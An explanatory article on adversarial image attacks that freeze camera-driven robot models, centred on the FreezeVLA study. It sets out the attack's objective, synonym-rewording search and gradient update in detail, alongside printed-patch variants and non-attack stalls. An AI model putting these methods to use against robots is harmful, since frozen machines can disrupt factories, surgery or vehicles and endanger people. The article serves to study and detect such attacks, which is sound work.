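# How Manipulated Images Can Freeze a Robot's Decision Loop, and How Such Stalls Are Detected and Ended

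## How a camera-driven robot decides, and what it means for it to freeze

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Researchers have tested such models mostly on robot arms that handle objects on a table, though *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists driving, surgical assistance and factory work among the uses developers are pursuing. Because the model acts on camera images, anyone who can alter those images can change how the robot moves. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered images slightly so that the model outputs "do nothing" whatever the instruction is. The robot then stands still with its task unfinished, and further instructions have no effect. The researchers call this an action-freezing attack and demonstrated it in simulation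 on three openly published models.

A robot stalls when it has an unfinished task but makes no progress, whatever the cause. Action freezing is a stall in which the model keeps producing outputs on time, but those outputs tell the robot to do nothing. In its decision loop, the robot repeatedly takes an image, chooses an action and carries it out. Following one pass through this loop helps explain how freezing can happen and why it can last.

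### One pass of the loop

Wang and colleagues illustrate their attack with the instruction "pick up the carrot". Suppose a robot arm receives this instruction and runs OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters, whose design *OpenVLA* (2024) describes in detail. The camera takes a picture, and the software scales it to 224 by 224 pixels. A vision encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes its content. A small network called the projector converts these lists into the format that a language model takes as input, so the model processes the patches alongside the words of the instruction, as if they were words too.

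The language model, here Llama 2, then outputs seven action tokens, which are symbols from a fixed set that the robot's software translates into movement. Six specify how far the hand should shift and turn, and the seventh controls the gripper. Each token represents one of 256 steps across the range of values that was usual in the training data. Once the software has translated all seven, the hand shifts a little towards the carrot, the camera takes another picture, and the loop starts again. On one high-end consumer graphics card, this happens about six times a second.

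According to Li and colleagues, other VLA models all have a visual encoder, a language model and some kind of action decoder, but some also take in proprioception, the robot's own measurements of its joints. Some output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements from a single run of the model. A robot that uses action chunks carries out several movements before the model gets a new image.

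Most of these models learn by imitation. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations by predicting what the demonstrator did at each step. This training objective doesn't measure whether the robot finishes the task or how long it takes. On each pass, OpenVLA receives only the current image and the instruction, with no record of its earlier outputs. An arm that has stood still for a minute therefore gives the model the same input as one that just reached that position.

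A freeze behaves differently from most errors in a loop. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, warn that small mistakes grow as they pass from perception to decision to action and back: a bad movement leads to a worse view, which leads to a worse movement. In a freeze, the mistake doesn't grow, because the arm hasn't moved. The next picture is nearly the same as the last one, so the model will probably give the same answer. Wang and colleagues argue that attacks causing wrong movements tend to shift the camera's view and so spoil their own altered image, whereas stillness keeps the view fixed and the attack in force. That seems right for a camera mounted on the robot in a quiet scene, but the argument is weaker where people and objects move through the picture, because the image then changes even if the robot doesn't move.

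### Small changes to an image, and who can make them

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered by optimisation so that a model gives an output of the attacker's choosing. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds in its definition of adversarial examples that the altered input stays similar to the original by some measure of distance. The usual measure in this field is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Wang and colleagues mostly use a budget of 4/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. An orange pixel of the carrot with the values 230, 120 and 40 might become 234, 116 and 44, a change hardly anyone would notice.

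Such tiny changes can matter because their effects can add up across the whole picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Imagine a crude model that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and acts if the total passes a threshold. Say all the weights have the same size *w*, some positive and some negative. If every number moves up or down by 4 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by 4*w* × √150,528, or about 1,550*w*. If someone instead raises the numbers with positive weights by 4 and lowers the others by 4, nothing cancels and the total shifts by 4*w* × 150,528, or about 600,000*w*. That is nearly 400 times as far, although each number still changes by only 4.

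A VLA model is much more complicated than a weighted sum, but the same trick works on it in small steps. Anyone who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel value to make a chosen output more likely. They change the values slightly, compute the gradient again, and repeat until they reach a set limit.

That requires white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the model's internals. NIST notes that this is a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test a system against the worst case. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's full architecture and parameters but can't see or change the user's instruction, so one image has to work against many instructions. White-box access is more realistic when the model is free to download,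 as OpenVLA is. But a robot's owner may have trained the downloaded model further, in which case the attacker's copy no longer matches it exactly.

The attacker also does not need access to the camera's data stream. An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted area that works when the camera can see it, and the attacker can change its pixels by any amount because the patch is small. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) generate patches that look like ordinary printed pictures, and one version of their method needs only the actions that the model returns. In their tests, a printed patch kept a real Franka arm still, and the arm resumed moving when they removed the patch.

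Security engineers distinguish attacks on a system's integrity from attacks on its availability. NIST describes an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform against its purpose and produce outputs that suit the attacker, and an availability breakdown as disrupting people's timely and reliable access to the system's services. For a robot, an integrity violation usually means a wrong action, while an availability breakdown means a late action or none. NIST classifies altered inputs as integrity attacks, and inputs that increase a model's computing time or energy use as availability attacks.

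Action freezing has features of both integrity and availability attacks. An altered input changes the model's output, as in an integrity attack, but the robot stops providing its service. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, classifies freezing by its result, as an availability failure. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, are more careful and call denial of action "availability-adjacent", because the model does no extra computation. The result is what matters to the robot's owner, but the choice of defence also depends on how the attack works, because a cap on computing time does nothing about a model that answers promptly.

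### Safety, liveness and a deadline

Most rules for robots forbid something. For example, an arm must not hit a person, leave its workspace or squeeze too hard. A frozen arm satisfies all of these rules without doing its job. Computer science has had terms for the difference between avoiding forbidden actions and completing a task since the 1970s.

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the things one might want to prove about a program into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put it in terms of a "bad thing" that never happens and a "good thing" that eventually does, and gave liveness a formal definition. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences.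 Write σ for a full run, σᵢ for its first *i* states, α for any finite beginning and β for any infinite continuation. Then *P* is a safety property if

$$\sigma \not\models P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \not\models P$$

and a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \models P.$$

When a run breaks a safety property, there is a definite point after which nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Liveness properties have no such point, because after any finite beginning, the run can still continue in a way that does what the property requires.

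"A program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties," Lamport (2025) writes in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*. The word "safety" is misleading here, because inaction can also cause harm. Wang and colleagues give three hypothetical examples: a disrupted manufacturing process, a halted surgical procedure and a vehicle collision after a sudden stop.

So what a stalled robot violates has to be a liveness property. A suitable one is that a valid open instruction is eventually followed by progress, completion or a reported failure. It has the form that Alpern and Schneider call "leads-to", in which every event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another, and in the notation of temporal logic it reads

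$$\Box\,\big(\text{open instruction} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,(\text{progress} \lor \text{completion} \lor \text{reported failure})\big),$$

where □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". Because of the □, one twitch towards the carrot isn't enough. The instruction is still open after the twitch, so the requirement applies again, and it keeps applying until the arm has the carrot or the robot reports that it can't get it. Reported failure is on the list because some instructions are impossible. If there is no carrot on the table, the right behaviour is to say so.

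No finite log can prove that the arm has violated liveness, which only requires it to move eventually. Suppose the arm has stood still for an hour. At six passes a second, the log holds 21,600 answers, all of them "do nothing", but the requirement is still unbroken because the arm might move on the next pass. Lamport concedes in his book that liveness is useless in theory for this reason, since a program that must eventually finish might take a billion years. He still finds it useful in practice, because working out why a program must finish helps one judge whether it will finish soon enough. That helps a designer, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to intervene when an arm has stopped moving.

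For a real robot, one therefore replaces "eventually" with a deadline, so that progress, completion or a reported failure must follow within *D* seconds. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response within a fixed time "has many characteristics of safety", whereas a response at some unspecified time is a classic case of liveness. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac (2023), in *Quantitative safety and liveness*, distinguish the two by whether a finite beginning of a run can falsify the property. A deadline makes this possible. If *D* is ten seconds, then after about sixty passes without progress the robot has broken the requirement, at a moment that can be found in the log, and nothing it does afterwards can change that. A program can check for this while the robot runs, using a clock and some way to tell whether the robot is making progress, which is much harder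 to provide than the clock.

Someone also has to choose *D*, because the logic does not determine its value. Ten seconds is ample for reaching towards a carrot but far too short for waiting for a pot to boil.

### Three ways to stand still

In a case of action freezing, the software's log looks normal even though the arm has stopped short of the carrot. The software still receives images and produces outputs at the usual rate, but each output amounts to no movement.

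Measuring the time between image and action shows when the model's answers are coming late, because that time grows. The arm finishes its last movement or chunk and then has nothing to carry out. Heavy load on the computer can cause this, as can a latency attack, an input built to make the model compute for longer. Gu and colleagues note that such an attack may leave the model's output unchanged, so the movement can be correct for the image but arrive after the scene has changed.

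If the software records its reasons, a deliberate halt after a supposed hazard leaves a different trace, with a refusal or stop command logged alongside the hazard that prompted it. The halt may be justified, or an attacker may have caused it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* describes research in which false safety triggers make a robot controlled by a language model refuse or stop repeatedly.

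Without the log and the stopwatch, each case looks much the same to an observer, because the arm isn't moving. Wang and colleagues argue that people and monitoring software can easily mistake a frozen robot for one that is on standby or has finished its job, which would delay any intervention. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

Action freezing breaks the deadline requirement as soon as *D* runs out, and late answers break it if the delay is long enough. A halt that the robot reports doesn't break it, even if the hazard was imaginary, because the halt counts as a reported failure. An attacker who can keep triggering false alarms could therefore keep the carrot on the table indefinitely without the robot missing a deadline.

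## How a model's output comes to mean "do nothing"

Wang and colleagues call whichever output symbol leaves the robot motionless a "freeze token". The symbol differs between models because each model's software turns outputs into movement differently. For SpatialVLA and π₀ ("pi-zero", from the company Physical Intelligence), they name an end-of-sequence token, and for OpenVLA, a special "do nothing" token. But the paper *OpenVLA* describes no such token. Each of the model's 256 action tokens stands for a value within a range, so one has to work out which of them amount to no movement.

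### Seven values close to zero

For each of OpenVLA's seven values, the 256 steps are bins of equal width between the 1st and 99th percentiles of that value in the training data. The developers overwrote the last 256 entries in the language model's vocabulary with tokens for the bins. All seven values use the same 256 tokens, and a token's position in the sequence determines which value it sets. For example, the first three positions set shifts along the three axes.

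PyTorch, a machine-learning library, documents how software reverses this. It looks up the centre of the bin on a scale from −1 to 1, then stretches that scale back to the original range. With the bins numbered from 0 to 255, and *q*₁ and *q*₉₉ for the two percentiles, bin *k* gives the movement

$$q_{1} + \left(k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{q_{99} - q_{1}}{256}.$$

As an invented example, suppose the forward and backward movements in the training data run from −25 to +39 mm per step. Each bin is then 0.25 mm wide, and zero falls on the edge between bins 99 and 100, whose centres are −0.125 and +0.125 mm. If the up and down movements run from −32 to +32 mm, the bins next to zero are 127 and 128. The token for bin 100 therefore moves the hand forward by only 0.125 mm when it comes first in the sequence, but lowers the hand by nearly 7 mm when it comes third.

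Even the bin nearest zero may not keep the arm perfectly still. At six passes a second, repeated steps of 0.125 mm in the same direction add up to 4.5 cm in a minute, unless the arm's controller ignores such small steps. This is the worst case for these figures, since code that places the bin edges slightly differently can put a bin's centre almost exactly on zero.

The gripper's value, by contrast, sets a state. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of attacks on VLA models, defines 0 as open and 1 as closed. An arm that already holds the carrot does nothing only if the seventh token keeps the gripper closed. The "do nothing" token that Wang and colleagues mention is therefore probably shorthand for a combination of seven tokens, which depends on the training data and on whether the gripper is open.

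### An end marker with nothing before it

SpatialVLA needs fewer tokens for each movement. Qu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialVLA*, use three: one for the shift, one for the rotation and one for the gripper. The model outputs a chunk of several movements and then an end-of-sequence token, which is how language models normally mark the end of an answer. A chunk of four movements would take twelve tokens and then the end marker. If an altered image makes the end marker the most likely token at the very start, the model stops there and the chunk is empty. The attacker has to control one token, where OpenVLA would require seven in a row. (OpenVLA was still the easier of the two to freeze in Wang and colleagues' tests, so the number of tokens can't be the whole story.)

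An empty chunk contains no command, so the arm's next action depends on the robot's software. The software might hold the arm's position or repeat the last command, which has the same effect if that command was a target position. But OpenVLA's commands are displacements, so repeating "5 mm forward" would move the hand another 5 mm each time instead of freezing the arm.

The software can also respond to an empty output by running the model again. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) ran four imitation-learning models on a low-cost physical arm. The software kept a queue of predicted movements, and when the queue ran out, the loop waited while the model computed the next chunk of movements. If that chunk were empty, the queue would still be empty, and a loop like this would immediately run the model again.

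Some software would classify a frozen robot as finished. The program in *Practice Makes Policies* (2026) allows at most 25 rounds of inference and treats a run as converged once every joint has changed by less than 0.02 for eight inference steps in a row. A frozen arm would pass that test after eight steps. This gives some support to Wang and colleagues' warning that a freeze can look like a completed task, although the arm in that paper wasn't under attack.

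### How one bad output lasts

Holding position and asking again seems a sensible response to an empty answer when the cause is brief, such as a dropped camera frame or a hand over the lens, because the next image will be better and the robot will carry on. If an attack stays in the picture, the same rule keeps the robot still, because asking again about an unchanged scene brings the same answer, at least from a model that always picks the most likely token.

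*Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) measured a similar effect in robots that nobody had attacked. The paper considered whether arms got stuck because the model kept predicting the same poor movement or because it switched rapidly between different ones. The predicted movements varied about a sixth as much in idle states as elsewhere (a variance of 0.00038 against 0.0023), which suggests that the model was repeating the same movement.

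### Robots that freeze without an attack

People recording a demonstration rarely start moving immediately. In Cowling's demonstrations, the operator sat still for a median of 2.8 seconds, or 84 frames at 30 frames per second. Those frames show nearly the same scene, and the correct answer is "stay" in nearly all of them, changing to "go" only at the end. A model that sees one frame at a time and imitates the most common response will stay put, so it never reaches the frames where the demonstrator is moving.

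The OpenVLA team had this problem with BridgeData V2, a collection of robot demonstrations. In its original version, the first step of every demonstration was an all-zero movement, and a model trained on it often predicted all zeros and froze. Removing that step from the data fixed most cases. RT-2-X, a closed model with 55 billion parameters, had the same fault, but the team couldn't retrain it, so they always used its second-most-likely action. Using the second choice only when the first was all zeros worked less well, possibly because the extra query interrupted the arm's movement.

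For LIBERO, the simulated tasks on which Wang and colleagues later tested their attack, OpenVLA's developers had to go further and remove every step in which the hand barely moved and the gripper didn't change, because otherwise the model froze indefinitely at certain points. Wang and colleagues also found that random noise froze OpenVLA about one time in twelve but never froze the other two models. OpenVLA may already be close to standing still in some scenes, which would make it easier for an attacker to freeze.

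Cowling reports the clearest experiment on a physical arm. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket, and in 282 of 1,340 episodes it never started. The table shows the main comparison. In every row but the last, the model learned from demonstrations that still included the idle period at the start.

| Model | Length of predicted chunk | Episodes in which the arm never started |
|---|---|---|
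| ACT | 3.3 s | 0 of 300 |
| π₀.₅ | 1.7 s | 0 of 310 |
| SmolVLA | 1.7 s | 94 of 200 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.6 s | 106 of 110 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle opening removed | 1.6 s | 15 of 150 |

Removing a few seconds of stillness from each recording nearly eliminated the failure in Diffusion Policy. The trimmed and untrimmed versions ran on different days, but a change in the equipment is unlikely to explain the difference. When Cowling retrained an untrimmed model and tested it alongside the trimmed ones, it still failed to start in 9 of 10 episodes.

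Cowling suggests that the length of the chunk matters. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict less than two seconds ahead, so at the start of a typical demonstration the whole chunk they learn to imitate contains no movement. ACT predicts far enough ahead to include the first movement. But π₀.₅ contradicts this explanation, because it predicts only 1.7 seconds ahead and started every time. An ordinary change in the image, which nobody had optimised, also affected whether models started. Five untrimmed Diffusion Policy models started in 16 of 50 episodes in bright light and 2 of 50 in dim light.

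Filtering out idle frames is now common, though the cut-off varies. *SCAP* (2026) removes a step only if no joint moves by more than 0.0001 radians and the gripper's width changes by less than 0.0001 metres. *Practice Makes Policies* uses a looser joint limit of 0.001, and its idle frames came from a robot waiting for another model to finish reasoning.

In *Exploiting Policy Idling*, idling accounted for 84.9% of the failures of one model trained on unfiltered demonstrations. Filtering out small movements and executing more of each action chunk before taking a new observation avoided the pauses, but could lower overall performance. Some small movements matter, particularly in tasks that require precision. A filter that removes all stillness would presumably also remove deliberate waiting, such as holding a cup steady while it fills.

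Models can also be bad at staying still when they should. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) kept the starting scene fixed and changed only the instruction. On two versions of GR00T, a VLA model from Nvidia, the instruction determined which task the robot carried out, but the robot started moving even when the instruction was impossible to follow. In a further test, adding "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six model versions. A model fine-tuned to hold still on meaningless instructions completed no tasks when given them, but it didn't reliably stay still. The scene may have more influence than the instruction over whether a robot starts, which could help explain why an altered image can override what the user says. This is only a guess, because the study didn't alter any images.

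### What froze in π₀?

OpenVLA and SpatialVLA choose tokens from a list, but π₀ produces its movements as continuous numbers. As *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) explains, it adds an "action expert" to a vision-language model and generates a whole chunk from random noise by flow matching. The action expert starts with random numbers and repeatedly nudges them towards a plausible movement. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the procedure for ten steps, which amounts to

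$$a \approx x_1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} v(x_{t_k}, t_k, c),$$

where *x*₁ is the random starting point, *c* stands for the image and the instruction, *v* is the correction that the network computes at each step, and *a* is the finished chunk.

This procedure always fills the chunk, so there is no end marker for an attacker to trigger. To freeze such a model, an image has to push every number in the chunk towards "no movement". If the numbers are displacements, each must end at zero, so the ten corrections must average its starting value, such as 0.8 or −1.3, to cancel it. If they are target positions, as on Cowling's arm, all 300 numbers (six joints for each of 50 movements) must match the arm's current pose.

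The image also has to work for almost any starting noise, because each run of the model begins from a new random draw. A model that predicts 1.7 seconds at a time runs about 18 times in 30 seconds. If each run independently had a 90% chance of keeping the arm still, the arm would have about an 85% chance of moving at least once in that time.

A flow-matching model can nevertheless stand still for a long time. SmolVLA did so for the full 30 seconds in nearly half of Cowling's episodes. In those episodes, its commanded joint angles strayed from the starting pose by a median of 7 degrees, so a freeze in such a model may look like slight wandering, with no exact zeros to search for in a log. When SmolVLA did start moving, it took a median of 3.6 seconds, and one start in ten came after 16 seconds. Such delays are to be expected if the arm sometimes had to wait until the model randomly sampled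 an action that got it moving.

Wang and colleagues' account of π₀ is puzzling. They write that π₀ marks the end of a movement sequence with an end-of-sequence token, which their attack tries to trigger, but their own appendix lists π₀ with a continuous diffusion head, which has no such token. *AttackVLA* reports results of the same attack for a different model, π₀-fast. Its success rates are identical to those Wang and colleagues report for π₀ on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, averaging 59.8%.

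π₀-fast does output tokens. It uses a method called FAST, which *Physical AI* (2026) describes as a kind of compression. FAST turns each movement curve into a set of slow and fast waves, rounds most of the fast ones to zero, and packs what remains into tokens. An end-of-sequence token makes sense for a model like this. Even so, stillness would depend on what the software does with an empty sequence. If it fills the gap with zeros before stretching the scale back to the original range, the arm gets the middle of the range, which in the invented forward-and-backward example above is 7 mm forward at every step.

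Most likely, Wang and colleagues tested π₀-fast and called it π₀. The two papers share two authors, and their figures for OpenVLA and SpatialVLA also match exactly, so *AttackVLA* probably reused the earlier results and corrected the name. *AttackVLA* may instead have the wrong name. A third possibility follows from Cowling's observation that π₀.₅ inherits a vocabulary output layer that it never uses to predict movements. If π₀ has one too, an attack could make "end of sequence" the top choice in that layer without affecting the arm. Neither paper shows that this happened, and ruling it out would require the experiment's code.

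If the model was π₀-fast, Wang and colleagues' results concern only models that output tokens. Flow-matching models might be harder to freeze. Gao and colleagues corrupted individual bits in the stored parameters of several VLA models. Corrupting one to five well-chosen bits reduced task success to zero in models that output tokens or predict movements directly, while flow-matching models took roughly 100 to 300. However, Gao and colleagues were trying to make tasks fail and didn't try to hold an arm still with an image.

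## How one image is made to work against any instruction

Making a model produce an output that keeps the robot's arm still is a standard problem when the attacker knows that output and what the user will ask for. Wang and colleagues study the harder case where the attacker knows the model and controls the image but can't see the instruction.

The attacker can still guess much of what the robot will be asked. OpenVLA and SpatialVLA put every instruction into the same question, "What action should the robot take to …?", so only the end of the sentence is unknown. The scene also limits what a user is likely to ask for. Wang and colleagues gave images to o3, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it for tasks a robot might do there. One of its suggestions, "place the moka pot on the burner", is close to the LIBERO task "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it".

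### Why one instruction isn't enough

A VLA model's output depends on both the image and the instruction, so the gradient changes when the instruction does. A change to the image that promotes freezing under "pick up the carrot" may therefore make freezing less likely under "wipe the table".

In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested models that answer questions about pictures in text. They altered pictures to make the models answer "unknown" to any prompt, using a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the one Wang and colleagues mostly use. On Flamingo, images optimised with a single prompt succeeded in 22% of tests, compared with 62% for images optimised with ten prompts.

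A crude calculation shows why adding prompts helps so much. Suppose the gradient at each pixel value is the sum of a part of size 1 that is the same for every instruction and a part that varies randomly between instructions, with a standard deviation of 3. An attacker who optimises for one instruction moves each value in the direction its gradient indicates. Each change shifts the model's output by about 2.5 on average for that instruction but only about 0.26 for any other, because most of the changes follow the part of the gradient specific to the chosen instruction.

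Suppose the attacker first adds up the gradients for 20 instructions. The shared parts add up to 20, while the random parts mostly cancel and typically come to 3 × √20, or about 13. Following this sum shifts the output for a new instruction by about 0.86, more than three times as far as before. With ten instructions the shift would be 0.71, and it can't exceed 1 however many instructions are used.

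Luo and colleagues also found that using more than ten prompts helped little. They raised success on Flamingo to 74% by changing the prompts during the optimisation so that each one worked against the image. Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in *Revisiting CroPA* and confirmed that the simpler method doesn't catch up even with more prompts.

### Rewording the instructions to make freezing harder

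Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to robots. Luo and colleagues had adjusted the lists of numbers by which a model represents words, whereas FreezeVLA replaces whole words with synonyms. Its objective is

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{p_i^\star\in\mathrm{Syn}(p_i)} L(x',p_i^\star),\qquad L(x',p)=-\log \Pr(\text{freeze}\mid x',p;\theta).$$

Here *x* is the original image and *x′* the altered one. The expression under "min" keeps *x′* within the perturbation budget ε. The starting instructions are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, with *N* = 20 in the main experiments. Syn(*p*ᵢ) is the set of versions of instruction *i* that one can reach by swapping words for synonyms, and *p*ᵢ* is the version under which the model is least likely to freeze. Pr is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the freeze token. (The paper prints the maximum outside the sum, which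 comes to the same thing because the method rewords each instruction separately.)

*L* is the negative logarithm of the freeze probability, so it falls as freezing becomes more likely. A probability of 0.01 gives an *L* of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.1. If standing still takes several tokens, as it appears to in OpenVLA, *L* is the sum of the negative logarithms of their probabilities.

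The inner step searches for the hard wordings. For each instruction, the software uses gradients to find the word with the most influence on *L* and replaces it with a synonym from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It keeps the new wording if the freeze probability stays the same or falls, and otherwise restores the old word.

Suppose the image gives "pick up the carrot" a freeze probability of 0.30 and "lift the carrot" only 0.10. The software switches to "lift the carrot", which raises *L* for that instruction from 1.2 to 2.3. If "wipe the table" has a freeze probability of 0.60 and "wipe the board" has 0.75, the software keeps "wipe the table". The outer step then alters the image to lower the sum of *L* over the current wordings, 2.3 + 0.5 = 2.8.

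*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry and others, 2017) used a min-max problem of this type for defence. The inner step finds the most damaging image, and the outer step trains the model to withstand it. FreezeVLA leaves the model unchanged and instead optimizes the image so that it still works when the instruction is reworded.

Mądry and colleagues point out that a low worst-case loss guarantees a low loss on every permitted input. For a model that freezes when it outputs one particular token and always picks the most likely token, a worst-case *L* below 0.69 would guarantee a freeze under every permitted rewording, because the freeze token would always have more than half the probability. FreezeVLA doesn't provide this guarantee. Its search tries one swap at a time and may miss the hardest wording, and even a perfect search would cover only rewordings of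 the 20 starting instructions. Whether the image also works on a user's own instruction has to be tested.

### One pixel value under two instructions

For the outer step, FreezeVLA uses projected gradient descent (PGD). This method moves every pixel value a small, fixed distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then brings back any value that has gone beyond the permitted range. With *n* as the step number and α as the step size, the update is

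$$x'_{n+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x'_n-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{x'_n}L(x'_n,p_i^\star)\Big).$$

Here ∇ is the gradient, "sign" keeps only its direction at each pixel value, and "Clip" holds the changed image within ε of the original.

Wang and colleagues print a plus sign where this formula has a minus. The plus conflicts with their objective, because adding the gradient of *L* raises *L* and makes freezing less likely. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, derive the minus for attacks that aim at a chosen output, and Luo and colleagues also subtract. The documentation of Captum, a software library that includes PGD, gives both forms, with the gradient added to move away from the correct answer and subtracted to move towards a chosen one.

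The error may come from Torchattacks, the library Wang and colleagues based their settings on. Its code always adds, but when the attack targets a chosen output, it first reverses the sign of the loss, which has the same effect as subtracting. A formula copied from the code without that reversal would look like the printed one. The experiments almost certainly adjusted the images in the right direction, since those images froze the models far more often than random noise did.

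The table shows how the update changes a single colour value of 120 in the picture of the carrot. A step of 1/255 changes the value by one level, and the budget of 4/255 keeps it between 116 and 124. The gradients are invented. A positive gradient means that raising the value would raise *L* and make freezing less likely.

| Image step | Gradient for "lift the carrot" | Gradient for "wipe the table" | Sum | Value after the step | Value after clipping |
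|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.008 | −0.003 | +0.005 | 119 | 119 |
| 2 | +0.007 | −0.003 | +0.004 | 118 | 118 |
| 3 | +0.006 | −0.002 | +0.004 | 117 | 117 |
| 4 | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.002 | 116 | 116 |
| 5 | +0.005 | −0.004 | +0.001 | 115 | 116 |
| 6 | +0.002 | −0.006 | −0.004 | 117 | 117 |

The gradients for the two instructions have opposite signs. An attacker who optimised only for "wipe the table" would have raised the value to 124, which is the wrong direction for the carrot instruction. When the gradients are added, the larger one determines the sign of the sum, and so which way the value moves. The size of the sum doesn't affect how far it moves, so +0.001 has the same effect as +0.005. By the sixth step, the rest of the image has changed enough to reverse the sign of the sum, and the value starts to rise again.

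Instructions that already freeze the model have little influence on this sum. The gradient of *L* with respect to the model's score for the freeze token has size 1 − Pr, which is 0.01 for a wording with a freeze probability of 0.99 and 0.90 for one with a probability of 0.10. The inner step adds to this effect by repeatedly replacing wordings that freeze the model with wordings that don't.

Wang and colleagues run 100 image steps, although any pixel value can reach its limit in four. The remaining steps allow each value to change direction as the other values and the wordings change. Kurakin and colleagues, who also moved one level at a time, would have used only five steps for a budget of 4, but they had no changing instructions. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test pictures and found that it nearly always ended at a similar loss. This suggests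 an attacker loses little by running it only once, at least on the small image classifiers they tested, where the objective stayed fixed.

### Settings and cost

Before each of the 100 image steps, FreezeVLA runs ten rounds of rewording on each of the 20 instructions, for a total of 20,000 attempted swaps per image. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers to balance computation against effectiveness. In their tests on SpatialVLA, adding image steps helped most up to about 200 steps, while rewording beyond 15 to 20 rounds helped little. Raising both to the maximum didn't always give the best result.

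A possible reason is that the wordings change too fast for the image updates to compensate. FreezeVLA makes ten rounds of changes to the wordings for each image step. Luo and colleagues did the reverse and updated the image several times for each change to a prompt. When they updated both equally often, large changes to the prompts could stop the optimisation from converging. FreezeVLA's changes are probably large, because it swaps whole words.

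The attack is too slow to run inside a robot's decision loop. Mittal and colleagues used the method of Luo and colleagues to alter 50 pictures on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory, which took more than six hours, or about seven minutes per picture. FreezeVLA would have to be thousands of times faster than that to keep up with OpenVLA's loop, so an attacker probably has to prepare the image in advance, for a view that will change little.

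The objective also contains only one original image, so it covers many instructions for a single scene, and a different scene needs a new optimisation. When Luo and colleagues tried their alterations on new prompts paired with new images, the success rate was close to zero.

Later attacks optimise across varied scenes. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) averages over many images and instructions to produce a single patch. *UniTexture* (2026) optimises an object's surface pattern in a similar way, drawing evenly on several tasks and on different positions of the object. The patch is meant to cause wrong movements and the pattern is meant to steer the robot towards movements the attacker chooses, so neither is a freezing attack.

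### How a scale became a cable car

The inner step checks only whether a new wording makes freezing less likely, not whether it keeps the original meaning or makes sense at all. In an example from Wang and colleagues, "put the bowl on the scale" first becomes "put the bowl on the weighing machine", a fair synonym. In the next round of image optimisation, the destination becomes "the consider automobile", then "the see car", and finally "the see cable car".

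Each swap is defensible on its own, but the chain changes the meaning. In Open English Wordnet, a current version of the database, "machine", "automobile" and "car" share one meaning, and "car" and "cable car" share another. "Weighing" changed in the same way, since to weigh an option is to consider it, and to consider something is to see it in a certain light. One of o3's instructions began with a metal can inside a wicker hoop and ended as "place the metal bum inside the wickerwork bankroll".

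These examples come from the first two of the 100 image steps. Each round starts with the previous round's wordings, so most of the optimisation uses nonsensical text unless later swaps happen to restore the meaning.

Some of the early drift in wording could be close to a random walk among synonyms rather than a search for hard instructions. The first ten rounds of rewording take place before the image has changed, when the freeze probability is presumably tiny under any wording. The software also accepts swaps that make no difference.

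Nonsensical instructions could still help the attacker. Luo and colleagues improved their attack with altered prompts that corresponded to no readable text. Robots also tend to move when an instruction is impossible, as in the tests on GR00T, so freezing them under a nonsensical instruction is difficult. And "put the bowl on the see cable car" still shares most of its words with a normal request.

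The comparison with Luo and colleagues only partly holds, though, because their altered prompts stayed near the originals. For every altered word, the closest real word was still the original, whereas "cable car" is far in meaning from "kitchen scale". The pixel budget is also limited, and changes that make the image work for cable cars may make it work less well for requests that people actually make.

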